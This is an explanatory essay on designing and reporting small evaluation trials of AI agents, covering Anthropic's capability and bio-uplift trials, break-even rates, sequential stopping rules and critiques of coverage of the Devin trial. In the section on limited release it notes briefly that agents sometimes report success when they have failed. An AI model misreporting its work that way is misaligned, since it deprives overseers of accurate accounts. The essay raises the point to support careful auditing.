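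The combined score is less subjective than a survey, but it also has wide margins. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, with a 95% interval from 157.3 to 165.4, and Mythos Preview scored 158.9. Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration because Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. With an interval that wide and only a few models on the line, Anthropic could have missed a moderate acceleration.

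METR also tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR reported that it could not place an upper limit on the model's abilities with those tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident. When a model passes nearly every task in a set, running the set again gives no further evidence that the model lacks an ability, so the developer needs harder tasks.

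### Small biology trials

Anthropic uses another kind of small trial to judge whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Participants, usually biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience, write a protocol or plan with help from a model, and experts grade it. In the three trials below, no participant fully succeeded.

| Trial | With the model | Full successes | 95% upper bound |
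|---|---|---|---|
| Virology protocol, Mythos Preview | 12 people | 0 | 22% |
| Threat scenario, Mythos Preview | 10 people | 0 | 26% |
| Threat scenario, Mythos 5 | 5 teams | 0 | 45% |

If one participant in twenty could have succeeded, a trial of ten people would still have had no successes 60% of the time. This is a serious limit, because a single success is enough for a catastrophe. The bounds also apply only to people like the participants, working under the same time limits. The five teams' results may not be independent, since all five teams had the same model and settled on the same broad kind of threat.

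Comparisons between small groups are uncertain. With ten people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a model's benefit only if the average person using the model outperforms about nine in ten of those without it. In the Opus 4.6 trial, Anthropic split twenty biologists into two groups, and those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. A trial of twenty people can detect an effect that large, but usually not the smaller differences between successive models.

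The virology trials show how noisy such differences are. Experts counted the critical errors in each protocol, out of a possible 18. Participants averaged 5.6 errors with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.6 group may have done worse than the Opus 4.5 group by chance, or because it had three days to finish instead of four. The control group in the Mythos Preview comparison had only six people.

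Anthropic also changed the threshold between rounds. It had earlier treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important sign of growing ability. With Opus 4.6 it lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the obstacles people would face in turning a protocol into laboratory work. The change did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose average was above both thresholds. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the old one, but twelve participants are too few to establish whether the true average is above or below 4.5.

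Another exercise tested whether a model can make up for missing expertise. In June, six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models and planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and Anthropic called this the strongest sign that Mythos 5 might replace scarce experts. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

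In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise using Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams, and the specialists did slightly better. Both exercises had too few teams for any ranking to reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. They also included no teams working without a model, so they can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without one. Expert ratings come from similarly few people. Of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it the lowest possible score.

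All of these trials evaluate written work. By contrast, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a pilot in which staff without laboratory experience did real bench work using either an AI model or only the internet.

Larger trials followed in 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the other group. Only about nine people completed them, so even this trial could not measure the effect on completion precisely. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

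The effect was much larger on biology problems that people solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 6.9. A strong result on such problems may therefore overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory, at least for novices using the models of 2025. Neither trial tested the models that Anthropic released in 2026.

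## The smallest designs that can settle a decision

A team deciding whether to use an agent needs to know whether the agent succeeds often enough to save more than it costs. Answering that rarely requires a precise success rate, so a small trial is often enough, even when its confidence interval is wide.

### The break-even rate

Suppose each attempt takes a developer 30 minutes to set up and check, and each success saves the 90 minutes the task would have taken by hand. At a success rate of p, the average gain per attempt is 90p − 30 minutes, so the agent saves time overall only if p is above one third. This break-even rate is the developer time an attempt takes divided by the time a success saves. In the earlier example of half-hour tasks, it was 33% when an attempt took 10 minutes of a developer's time and 67% when it took 20, so the agent's 60% success rate was enough only in the first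 case.

If the agent succeeds on 3 of 20 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 5% to 36%, which includes the break-even rate of one third. But with a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the true rate is above break-even is only about 5%. Twenty tasks are too few to distinguish a true rate of 10% from one of 25%, but both are below break-even, so the decision is the same.

| Successes in 20 | Chance that the true rate is above one third | Expected gain per further task |
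|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | −14 minutes |
| 5 | 25% | −5 minutes |
| 7 | 60% | +3 minutes |
| 9 | 88% | +11 minutes |
| 11 | 98% | +19 minutes |

A team can use the same posterior to decide whether more testing is worthwhile. After three successes, a team that rejects the agent has a small chance of missing a good one. Averaged over the posterior, the expected loss is about 0.19 minutes per future task, or 75 minutes over 400 tasks. Even a perfect trial could save no more than that, which is less than the 90 minutes of developer time that three more attempts would take. After seven successes, the same calculation gives about 16 hours, so another twenty tasks could be well worth running.

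Manski (2026) makes the same argument about medicine in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*. A doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating at once only needs to know whether the probability of illness is above a threshold that depends on the benefits and harms of treatment.

### Other priors and costly failures

Three successes in twenty settle the question only for a team without strong earlier evidence that the agent is good. Suppose a similar agent had succeeded on ten of twenty tasks, as in the earlier example. If the team counted all twenty results in its prior, the chance that the tested agent is above break-even would be about 49%. If it counted them as only four tasks' worth of evidence, because the two agents differ, the chance would be 11%. A team should try at least two priors and run more tasks if the priors lead to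 different decisions.

Failures can also cost more than the time spent supervising them. If each failure takes F extra minutes to clean up, the break-even rate becomes

(30 + F) / (90 + F)

If each failure takes an hour to clean up, the break-even success rate rises from 33% to 60%. After ten successes in twenty attempts, there is a 94% chance that the true success rate is above 33%, but only a 17% chance that it is above 60%.

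A rare disaster can have the same effect. If one task in a hundred ends in damage that takes 40 hours to repair, this adds an average of 24 minutes to each attempt, which also raises the break-even rate to 60%. An agent that completes half its tasks would then lose 9 minutes per task instead of saving 15. A trial of twenty tasks would probably include no such disaster, so the team has to estimate the repair time from other evidence or limit what the agent can damage.

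### Choosing between two agents

A similar argument applies when a team must pick one of two agents. Decision theorists call the loss from picking the worse one "regret". The average regret is the probability of picking the worse agent multiplied by the difference between the two. Large differences add little to average regret because the team is unlikely to pick wrongly, and small ones add little because a wrong pick does little harm.

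*Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015) gives a simple bound for trying both options on n cases each and choosing the one with the better average. Whatever the true success rates, the average regret is at most ε if n is at least about 0.18/ε². So 19 cases per option are enough to keep average regret within 10 percentage points, and 74 are enough to keep it within 5.

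The bound is cautious. For results that are simply pass or fail, a normal approximation puts the worst case for 20 tasks per agent at a difference of about 12 points. The worse agent would then win about 23% of the time, for an average regret of 2.7 points. By contrast, a trial needs about 95 tasks per agent for 80% power to detect a 20-point difference. A team can therefore choose sensibly between two agents long before it can show which is better. (If switching agents is expensive, the new one should have to win by enough to cover the cost.)

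Manski describes how this would change the size of a real trial, which compared removing lymph nodes with watching them in melanoma patients. Its planners enrolled 1,939 people, accepting a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival. This meant tolerating a regret of 0.17 × 5, or 0.85 points. Manski and Tetenov found that 488 people would have been enough to keep regret within that limit.

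Acting on a result that isn't statistically significant can be reasonable and still gain nothing. In an early trial of a drug pair for severe COVID-19, 19 of 99 treated patients died, compared with 25 of 100 who didn't get the drugs. The researchers reported "no benefit" because the confidence interval for the difference included zero, but Manski objects that a doctor could reasonably have found the result encouraging. The much larger RECOVERY trial later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. A team that picks an agent on similar evidence therefore shouldn't announce that it is the better one.

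### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A trial of fixed size often continues after its result is obvious. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, lets a team stop sooner. The team first chooses two success rates, one too low to be useful and one clearly good enough, such as 50% and 80%. After each task, it calculates how many times more likely the results so far are at 80% than at 50%. A success multiplies this ratio by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and a failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. For a 5% risk of error each way, the trial ends in favour of 80% when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and in favour of 50% when it falls to 1/19.

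The trial ends after seven straight successes, because 1.6⁷ is about 27, or after four straight failures, because 0.4⁴ is about 1/39. One failure almost exactly cancels two successes, so the team can keep score by hand, adding one point for a success, subtracting two for a failure, and stopping at +7 or at −7 or below.

The test takes an average of about 12 tasks if the true rate is 50% and 14 if it is 80%, by Wald's approximation. The true averages are about two tasks longer because the score can overshoot its limits. A fixed design with the same error rates needs about 24 tasks by the normal approximation and 28 when calculated exactly. The test saves the fewest tasks when the agent's true rate is between 50% and 80%. If the rate is two thirds, the test takes about 26 tasks on average and sometimes far more, so the team should set a maximum in advance.

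*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to check whether a change has made an agent worse, and adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the evidence runs out before the test reaches a decision. In experiments with three kinds of agent work, the test cut the number of runs by 78%. Studies of robots also found large savings, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that scores with partial credit can save even more trials than pass-or-fail scores.

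The tasks must come in random order, because seven straight successes mean little if the developers start with the easy ones. Stopping early also exaggerates the success rate, since a trial that ends after seven straight successes has an observed rate of 100%. The team can conclude that 80% describes the agent much better than 50%, but it shouldn't publish 100% as the agent's success rate.

### Two stages

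Wald's test requires a grade after every task, which is awkward when a team runs tasks overnight or in parallel. Cancer researchers often use a design that Simon proposed in 1989, which has a single early check. *Optimal, minimax and admissible two-stage design for phase II oncology clinical trials* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tabulates several versions.

Suppose an agent is not worth adopting at a success rate of 30% but would be at 50%. The team accepts a 5% risk of adopting it at 30% and a 20% risk of rejecting it at 50%. Simon's "optimal" design starts with 15 tasks and stops if five or fewer succeed. Otherwise the team runs another 31 and adopts the agent if at least 19 of the 46 succeed. An agent with a true rate of 30% has a 72% chance of five or fewer successes in the first stage, so the average length for such an agent is

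15 + 0.28 × 31 ≈ 23.6 tasks

The design stops testing bad agents quickly, but it also stops some good ones too early. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 15% chance of failing the first stage, which accounts for most of the 20% risk of wrongly rejecting it. Kim and Schell (2019), in *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs*, consider this chance of wrongly stopping early too high in many cases. Simon's "minimax" design has the smallest possible maximum number of tasks. It starts with 19 tasks, stops if the agent succeeds on six or fewer, and otherwise continues to a total of 39 tasks and requires at least 17 successes. It wrongly stops a 50% agent early only 8% of the time, and it tests a 30% agent on an average of 25.7 tasks. The minimax design is the better choice for a team that expects most candidates to be reasonably good.

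Neither version stops early when the results are excellent. *Two-stage designs optimal under the alternative hypothesis* (Mander and Thompson, 2010) adds a rule for doing so and applies it to a drug trial that ran Simon's design separately on four types of tumour. If the observed response rates were the true ones, the four parts would have needed 98 patients on average with the rule and 140 without it.

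### Stopping when the result looks good

Stopping a trial early without a rule set in advance makes false findings more likely. In the earlier trial, a team knows that its present agent completes half its tasks, and calls a new agent better if it completes at least fifteen of twenty. A new agent that is only as good as the present one would pass about 2% of the time. If the team instead ran a one-sided significance test after every task and stopped as soon as p fell below 5%, five successes in the first five tasks would be enough to pass. The same agent would then pass within twenty tasks about 10% of the time.

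The risk grows with each look because every look is another chance for a lucky streak. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for a test at the 5% level and the stricter level that brings the total risk back to 5%:

| Looks at the data | Risk of a false finding | Level needed at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
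| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Correcting for repeated looks at the data can change a trial's conclusion. Pocock analyses a lymphoma trial as if it had five planned looks, which lowers the significance threshold at each look from 5% to 1.6%. The p-value at the last look fell between the two, so the better response to one drug combination was interesting but inconclusive.

Even when two agents are equally good, checking the results enough times will almost certainly produce a false finding that one is better. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated this with game-playing agents, checking an ordinary confidence interval continuously and stopping at the first favourable result. In 61% of 2,000 runs, it found a difference that did not exist.

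*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) gives a method for teams that want to check their results at any time. After each task, the team calculates the chance that the planned test would succeed if the new agent were no better than the old one on the remaining tasks. The team stops the trial if this chance reaches a set threshold. For the test that requires fifteen successes in twenty tasks, a 50% threshold means stopping when successes outnumber failures by nine. The risk of a false finding is then 4.1%, however often the team looks.

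In a Bayesian analysis, the posterior depends only on the results and the prior, not on the team's reason for stopping. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) defends continuous monitoring on these grounds. But the resulting probabilities are accurate only if the prior is. After five straight successes, a uniform prior gives a 98% chance that the agent's true success rate is above 50%. If a team tries dozens of agents and nearly all have true rates close to 50%, an agent with that streak has a much lower chance of being above 50%.

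*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends matching the stopping rule to the purpose of the test. A developer looking for a faulty model can stop when its score is clearly below a threshold, while one who needs a score for planning can stop when the interval around it is narrow enough. On a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text, accepting a margin of 2.5 points cut the cost of testing by 80%. The paper's implementation adds examples in batches of 100 and relies on a normal approximation, so it isn't suitable for a trial of twenty tasks.

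### A staged plan

Different kinds of question need different trials, which a team can run in order of cost. The numbers below suit a team with a few hundred tasks a year and a break-even rate of one third.

| Stage | Tasks | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Find common failures | 20, drawn at random | 3 or fewer successes, and no easy fix |
| Compare agents | 40 new ones, also drawn at random, each done by both agents | The winner has fewer than 19 successes |
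| Limited release | 300, of which people audit a random 60 | The third serious failure in the audits |

The first stage is for learning. In twenty tasks, a failure that affects one in ten has an 88% chance of appearing at least once. The developers should read the full record of every attempt, including the successes. They will probably then change the prompt, the tools or the agent's permissions. If they do, these twenty results can't count towards the second stage, because they come from an earlier version of the agent.

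The second stage runs the candidate and the present agent (or two candidates) on the same forty tasks. If their results differ on 30% of tasks, picking the one with more successes loses at most about 1.5 points of success rate on average. The team also has to check that the winner is worth using at all. With 19 successes in 40 and a uniform prior, there is a 97% chance that its true rate is above one third. If the alternative is doing the work by hand, the team can instead assign each task at random to the agent or to a person and compare the times.

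In the third stage, the agent does real work with limited permissions, and someone checks a random fifth of the tasks in detail. The sample has to include tasks that appear to have gone well, since agents sometimes report success when they have failed. If the release stops at the third serious failure in 60 audits, an agent that fails seriously on 10% of tasks would be stopped 95% of the time. That falls to 58% of the time for a failure rate of 5%, and 2% for a rate of 1%. A team that needs to detect a rate of 5% reliably must audit more tasks. Even if the 60 audits find no serious failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 5%. An irreversible harm, such as a deleted database, should end the release at once.

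The team can check this count as often as it likes without raising the risk of a false alarm. The count never goes down, so checking it early doesn't change whether it reaches the limit by the sixtieth audit.

Anthropic recommends a similar sequence of automated tests before launch, monitoring afterwards, and A/B tests once there is enough traffic, along with reading a sample of transcripts every week. It also advises keeping tasks that the agent passes reliably as a regression suite, which shows whether later changes break anything. When the model behind the agent changes, the team can rerun the forty tasks and start a new count of audits.

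### Pooling trials from several teams

Suppose four teams in a company each try the same agent on twenty tasks and get 3, 6, 8 and 11 successes. Treating these as one trial gives 28 successes in 80 tasks, or 35%, with a Wilson interval from 25% to 46%. But that interval assumes every team's work is equally hard for the agent.

A hierarchical model lets each team have its own success rate and treats those rates as draws from a common distribution. Bowyer and colleagues use such a model for related benchmark questions, and it can also serve for teams. It has an overall rate θ and a number d that describes how similar the teams are. Given these, the estimate for a team with k successes in n tasks is

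(dθ + k) / (d + n)

The other teams' results thus count as d extra tasks with a success rate of θ. If the teams are very alike, d is large and every estimate is close to the overall rate. If they have little in common, d is near zero and each team has to rely on its own trial.

In the example, the four rates vary more than chance alone would explain, and matching the extra variation gives a d of about 12. With this value, the model corrects for part of the luck in each team's result, raising the first team's estimate from 15% to 22.5% and lowering the last team's from 55% to 47.5%.

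The 80 tasks also provide less information about other teams than 80 independent tasks would. When d is 12, the correlation between two tasks in the same team is 1/(d + 1), or about 0.08, so the effective sample size is about 33. Even if we knew the overall average exactly, a fifth team's rate could be anywhere from roughly 12% to 63%.

Pooling is misleading when the decision depends on differences between teams. The overall 35% is just above the break-even rate of one third, which suggests that the agent is barely worthwhile for every team. The separate estimates suggest that the last team should use it and the first should not. The same problem arises in Mander and Thompson's example, where the response rates for four tumour types were 5 of 19, 16 of 41, 18 of 41 and 18 of 37, or 41% overall. Pooling would have hidden the weak result for the first type, but chance could easily explain the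 gap between that type and the others. The model's compromise between separate and pooled estimates is therefore reasonable here.

Four teams are too few to estimate d well, so its prior strongly affects the results. Bowyer and colleagues give d a prior with an average of 1, meaning related questions mostly succeed or fail together. Teams using the same agent are probably more alike than this prior implies, and the analyst should show results for several values.

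Trial results should be combined only if the teams used the same version of the agent, the same definition of success and similar rules about human help, because no statistical model can make up for trials that measured different things. Updating a pooled analysis after every new trial also means looking at the accumulating data repeatedly, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* describes methods to correct for this.

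### Speed against size

A longer trial gives a better decision but leaves fewer tasks to benefit from it. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) works out the best balance for medicine, where the total number of patients who need treatment includes those in the trial. The best trial size grows only with the square root of that total, N. If the alternative is known to succeed half the time and the prior for the new treatment is uniform, the formula simplifies to √N. For 100 patients the formula gives 10, and an exact calculation gives 9.

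With a break-even rate of one third, the same formula becomes √(2N). A team with 400 tasks should test the agent on about 28 of them, and one with 10,000 tasks on about 141.

N should count only the tasks a team expects to do before a better agent arrives. Stallard and colleagues also consider the case in which a new treatment may replace the tested one at any time, and they set N to the expected number of patients until then. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If a team with 400 tasks a year expects to change agents every three months, N is about 100 and the best trial has about 14 tasks. A 100-task trial would last until the team changed agents, leaving no tasks for its result to improve.

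*Test & Roll* (2018) supports the same conclusion for advertising. It points out that a significance test can require a sample larger than the entire population of customers. When the population is limited, tests too small to reach significance can still bring substantial profit.

In *Smaller clinical trials for decision making*, Graves, Barnett and colleagues (2018) repeatedly drew smaller samples from a trial of 710 heart patients, half of whom had received text messages with health advice. In samples of 100, the effect on cholesterol was usually not significant, but every sample supported the conclusion that the messages would save money and improve health. This agreement overstates the case for small trials, because all the samples came from the same 710 people and shared any chance error in the original result. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that the trial may have overestimated the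 effect, and that larger trials are better when rare harms matter, when costs may change later, or when there will be no second chance to run a trial.

Anthropic's guide advises developers who are improving an agent to start with 20 to 50 tasks. This doesn't imply that 50 such tasks can measure a success rate. The guide adds that mature agents may need larger and harder test sets to reveal smaller effects.

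As agents improve, the remaining gains become harder to detect. Telling an 80% success rate from 50% with a 5% risk of error each way takes about 24 tasks, but telling 95% from 90% takes about 290. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in robotics, where one close comparison needed about ten times as many trials as researchers normally run. An old test set can also hide progress. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests did not include the longer, more complex tasks on which the model had improved.

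A small difference may not justify a large trial, though. If a team has 100 tasks left, choosing an agent that succeeds 90% of the time over one that succeeds 95% of the time means about five more failed tasks, a much smaller loss than the effort of testing 290. For a company with 100,000 tasks, the same mistake means about 5,000 more failures, and testing a few hundred tasks first takes little effort by comparison.

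## Reporting a small trial and reading someone else's

A team can make a decision based on its own trial of twenty tasks, but everyone else has to rely on the write-up. The table lists what a write-up needs, the mistake each item prevents, and what Answer.AI's post on Devin contains.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents | Answer.AI's post |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, agent version, model and settings | Applying the result to a different agent | Length of the trial (a month), no dates or version |
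| Task pool and selection rule | Applying the result to different work | Missing |
| Every task, with its prompt and outcome | Having to take the total on trust | Every outcome, with descriptions instead of prompts |
| Exclusions and abandoned attempts | Overlooking failures that the team dropped | Missing |
| Grading rule and grader | Mistaking a lenient grader for a good agent | No rule, but comments on each task |
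| Human help and time spent | Crediting the agent with a person's work | Notes on some tasks |
| Planned number of tasks and reason for stopping | Mistaking a lucky streak for a success rate | Missing |
| Interval | Reading the observed rate as exact | Missing |
| Conflicts of interest | Overlooking a reason to prefer one result | Missing |
| What the team decided before it saw results | Trusting a definition that the team chose to suit the results | Missing |

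The full list of tasks is the most valuable item. Because Husain and colleagues published theirs, readers can regrade the inconclusive tasks, drop the two early successes, or check whether Devin did better on one kind of work. With only the total, readers could have calculated an interval and little else, and they could not have reconstructed the list.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the prompt's format alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case, but it shows why another team can't repeat Answer.AI's nbdev migration without the prompt, which the post leaves out "for brevity".

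A plan made in advance is convincing only if readers can tell that it was written before the trial. A dated file in the team's version control is enough. The team may still change the plan if it reports the change and the reason. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016), a checklist for reports of medical pilot trials, gives the example of a trial of early surgery. After assigning 11 patients, the researchers noticed that those in the standard-care group were also getting early surgery, because everyone had received a fast medical assessment. They changed the protocol so that only the early-surgery group got the fast assessment. Similarly, a team that discovers after four tasks that its agent can't reach the test server should fix the access and report those four attempts separately.

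### How three successes became "15 percent"

Husain and colleagues reported counts, which news sites treated as a general verdict on Devin. In *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, Tangermann called Devin "astonishingly bad at its job", with "a meager success rate of just 15 percent". The percentage is correct for those twenty tasks if the inconclusive ones count as failures. But the article doesn't mention that a different twenty tasks could easily have given 5% or 35%, or that Husain's team chose the tasks itself.

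TweakTown's headline, *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, also counts the inconclusive tasks as failures. The post recorded 14 failures, or 70%. TweakTown then describes the same trial twice, first as a test by three data scientists from Answer.AI and then as "another analysis" with similar results by Husain, Flath and Whitaker. A reader would think two teams had agreed. Two independent trials with three successes each would have narrowed the Wilson interval from 5–36% to 7–29%.

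ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations* reported the result as three successes in twenty, but called all twenty "coding tasks", although three were research tasks. It also included Cognition's advice to start with small tasks, which gives readers a reason why another team might get better results.

Tangermann also wrote that Answer.AI and Carl Brown, a software developer, had both found Devin far slower than any human coder. Husain and colleagues knew how long only one of their tasks took by hand. According to ITPro, Brown spent 36 minutes on a job that Devin failed after six hours. The claim about "any human coder" therefore rests on two tasks. A headline such as "Devin finished 3 of the 20 tasks one company gave it" would have been accurate and just as short.

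### The trials that nobody writes up

Even a perfectly reported trial can mislead if other teams ran similar trials and kept the results to themselves. Suppose 50 teams each try 20 tasks with an agent that succeeds half the time. The chance that a particular team sees five or fewer successes is

(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504) / 1,048,576 = 2.07%

The chance that at least one of the 50 teams does is

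1 − (1 − 0.0207)⁵⁰ ≈ 65%

That team is the most likely to write a post, because fifteen failures make a better story than ten. Its Wilson interval for five successes out of twenty, 11% to 47%, will exclude the true rate even though the team did nothing wrong. There is also a 65% chance that at least one team sees fifteen or more successes, and the vendor is likely to quote that team's result.

Collecting more posts doesn't correct for selective publication. If a thousand teams test the same agent and only those with five or fewer successes publish, about 21 posts will appear, with similar results and an average success rate of 23%. *I Gave Devin 10 Real Tasks. It Completed 3* (West, 2026) describes two weeks of giving Devin tickets from a backlog. Its result is consistent with Answer.AI's, but the two would agree just as well if teams with better results had not written about them.

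How far to discount a published result depends on whether the team would have published a different one. If teams publish whatever they find, three successes in twenty attempts are about 220 times as likely at a true success rate of 15% as at 50%. If they publish only when they see five or fewer successes, about 26% of published trials would have exactly three successes at a true rate of 15%, compared with about 5% at a true rate of 50%. Among published trials, the result is therefore only about five times as likely at the lower rate.

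Nobody outside Answer.AI knows which rule is closer to the truth. Husain and colleagues set out to fill a gap in detailed accounts of Devin, so they might well have published a good result too, which is a reason to discount their published result only modestly. A team can remove the doubt by announcing its trial before the first run and publishing the result whatever it is. Inside a company, a shared log of every trial, including the dull ones, has the same effect.

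### What a reader can correct

A reader with the full list of tasks can apply a stricter definition of success, merge related tasks or reweight the results, and can adjust for exclusions if the team counted them. But the reader can't work out which tasks the team considered but left out, or how much unrecorded help the agent had. The reader needs the agent's output to check whether the grader was lenient, and can only try several assumptions about unpublished trials, as above. If a decision depends on any of this missing information, the reader should ask the team or run another trial.

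A report that compares two agents on the same tasks should also state how many tasks each agent alone completed. Readers can't work this out from the totals, and overlapping confidence intervals don't always mean that the difference could be chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. It warns that a second model with 87 right may be no better, because the intervals overlap. The warning is sound for those scores. But suppose the second model answers the same questions and gets 89 right, including all 83 that the first got right. Its interval is 81% to 94%, which still overlaps with the first, yet the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.03.

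### How common good reporting is

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo cites this figure as the share that report any statistics. More of the papers defined what they were measuring (78%) or gave evidence that their benchmark measured it (53%).

The 16% is approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 across all the questions). The papers also introduce benchmarks and date from 2018 to 2024, so the figure doesn't measure how people report field trials now. Field trials may well report intervals less often, since those published as blog posts have no peer reviewer to request them.

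Sharing materials doesn't guarantee that others can check a result. Baltes and colleagues describe a review of 85 software-engineering papers from 2024 that centred on language models. Of the 18 that used OpenAI's models and shared their materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. A separate review of 72 papers on security and software engineering found at least one pitfall specific to language models in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these pitfalls.

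Checklists seem to improve reporting. Eldridge and colleagues cite several studies in which reports of medical trials improved after the adoption of CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials.

### Guidelines written for other studies

The existing guidelines cover studies that are larger or more formal than a team's trial of twenty tasks, so the team has to choose which items to follow.

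The CONSORT extension for pilot trials is the closest fit because it is written for small samples. A report that follows it gives the reason for the number of participants, any criteria set in advance for going ahead with a larger trial, the reason the trial ended, the number of participants included in each result, and a measure of uncertainty. All of these suit a trial of twenty tasks. The items on random assignment apply only if the team compares two conditions, such as work with and without the agent.

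Eldridge and colleagues advise against using a pilot trial to formally test whether a treatment works, since it usually has too little power. An agent trial that measures uplift should follow this advice and report the difference with its interval. A team that only wants to know whether one success rate is above a break-even rate can reasonably test that, if it set the rate beforehand. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* criticizes researchers who call a study a "pilot" just because it is small, with no larger study in mind. A team that will decide on the basis of its twenty tasks should not call its trial a pilot.

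Baltes and colleagues wrote their eight guidelines for research on software engineering. Those on model versions, prompts, the system around the model, session logs and limitations suit a small trial. They also recommend an open model as a baseline so that others can repeat the work, but a team deciding whether to buy one agent can skip this. Their advice on statistics also needs care because, as Arawjo points out, they suggest bootstrap comparisons, which are often unreliable in small samples.

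*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces AI 800-2, a draft for people who run automated benchmarks. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. It also treats internet access as an especially important setting, since an agent with access may look up the answers. A small trial should follow all of this advice.

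Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's suggestions to publish results for each task and release transcripts. When the Princeton researchers tested customer-service agents, they found from the transcripts that the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, which the final scores didn't show. They also want evaluators to report how severe the failures were and to run each task several times. Adding a column for severity takes a small team almost no extra work. Running each task five times, as the researchers do, is worthwhile mainly for a team that wants to measure consistency.

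NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* presents a second document, AI 800-3, which distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. NIST argues that evaluators should specify which one they are estimating. Every trial report should do this. NIST also demonstrates a regression model that estimates each question's difficulty from the results of 22 language models, but twenty results from one agent are far too few to fit such a model.

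Two other documents are less useful for writing up a small trial. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a draft method for organisations that design their own assessments, including those of agents, so it helps more with planning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, explicitly excludes tests of agents and the interpretation of results. Its advice to state the purpose before running anything, and to record every later change and its effect on the results, still applies.

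ISED's post has the shortest and best-fitting list of what to report. It covers the purpose, the method, the system and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. A report on a field trial should also describe the task pool, any human help and the stopping rule.

### A model report

A complete report of a small trial can fit in one paragraph with a table attached. The trial below is invented.

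> From 2 to 6 November 2026, we tested Agent X 3.2 (model M-4, default settings, no internet access) on bug reports for our billing system. We started with the 212 reports that users opened between May and October and developers have since fixed. We excluded 18 that contained customer data and drew 20 of the other 194 at random. We saved our plan, including the sample size, grading rule and break-even rate, on 30 October and did not change it. The agent received each report as written, with the code as it stood before the fix and a limit of two hours. We supplied passwords but no advice. An attempt succeeded if it passed the tests and a maintainer would merge it unchanged. Two maintainers graded the agent's patches mixed with developers' fixes, without knowing which were which. They agreed on 18 of the agent's 20 attempts and settled the other two by discussion. The agent succeeded on 13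 of 20 (65%, 95% Wilson interval 43% to 82%). One of the seven failures reached the time limit. Our break-even rate was 40%, and with a uniform prior there is a 99% chance that the true rate is higher. We will therefore use the agent for billing bugs, and a maintainer will review every patch. We paid the list price, and the vendor has not seen these results. The attached table lists each task's prompt and outcome and the minutes a developer spent on it.

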